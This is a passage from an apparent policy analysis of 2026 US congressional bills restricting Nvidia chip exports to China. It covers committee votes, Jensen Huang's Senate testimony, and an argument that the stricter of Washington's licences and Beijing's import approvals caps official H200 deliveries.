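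The committee evidently still thought the bill was needed after China's order. It approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, despite White House opposition, Roll Call (2026) reported. By then the bill included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) says that both no votes came from Republicans and that the bill had angered Trump's base, which thought it undermined his authority.

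In April the committee advanced several more export-control bills. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warned that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

The administration used the low deliveries to defend the licences, though Beijing had done much to keep deliveries low. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that exports were trivial and called this "the bottom line" for the American people, Quaggin reports. This argument did not satisfy Congress. By the next day, Senator Jim Banks had got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

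A scandal at Nvidia helped the bills more than anything else. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities suspect the executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, then said there was "a developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). A Justice Department official later said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

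Some conservatives still objected. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted the defence bill passed without chip controls that might harm the American industry. But *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says negotiators needed his approval, the last outstanding, to attach three bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

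| Bill | What it would do | Part of the December package? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track advanced chips sent abroad | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Yes |
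| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad | Not separately; the AI Overwatch Act covers remote access |

### Whether anyone changed position

Scott's endorsement was the clearest shift, but the Chinese order does not seem to have caused it. His opening statement at Huang's hearing that day concerned smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese companies use all three to get American chips outside the licensed H200 trade.

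Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were diverting Nvidia's chips to China, though he had once been certain that nobody was, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he still wanted older American chips to compete abroad wherever the government permits it, which Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable".

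Nvidia lobbied in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip bill, and Banks accused Huang of now claiming to support what the company had spent $5 million fighting. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. The White House told Mollman and Feldman that it had been "very consistent" in reserving the most advanced chips for American companies. Neither that position nor the package before Congress rules out H200 sales.

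Opponents did not soften their position either, although few chips had been delivered. EconoTimes reports that in December Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was still arguing that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

### The stricter government sets the flow

Because an H200 needs the consent of both governments, official deliveries cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits that they set:

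official deliveries ≤ min(American licences, Chinese approvals)

American licences covered up to 750,000 H200s, but China may have set a ceiling of 200,000 in July. If so, Washington could have cut its licences to 250,000 or doubled them without changing how many chips China could receive. Opponents of the sales who counted licences overestimated how much computing power China would gain in 2026, and supporters who did the same overestimated how much influence the United States would gain.

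For most of 2026, Beijing was stricter than Washington on the H200, but Washington is stricter on Blackwell chips and on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American restrictions on remote access could therefore reduce China's computing power immediately. A congressional veto over H200 licences would have little effect unless Beijing started letting the chips in.

American limits on chip exports and Chinese limits on imports also affect each other. Chinese officials moved against the H20 within weeks of Washington's decision to allow its sale again. The MATCH Act could have the opposite effect, because China would have more reason to admit American chips if it could make fewer of its own.

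| | Beijing admits H200s freely | Beijing rations them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington licenses H200s | Perhaps 850,000 to one million chips | Tens of thousands of chips |
| Washington refuses licences | Smuggled chips only | Smuggled chips only |

Beijing can change its decision on whether to admit H200s even after Washington has licensed their sale. An American official deciding how many to license therefore has to be willing to see all of them delivered, possibly when China needs them most. The official also cannot count on large sales to make China dependent on American chips, because Beijing can stop buying whenever Chinese chips are good enough.
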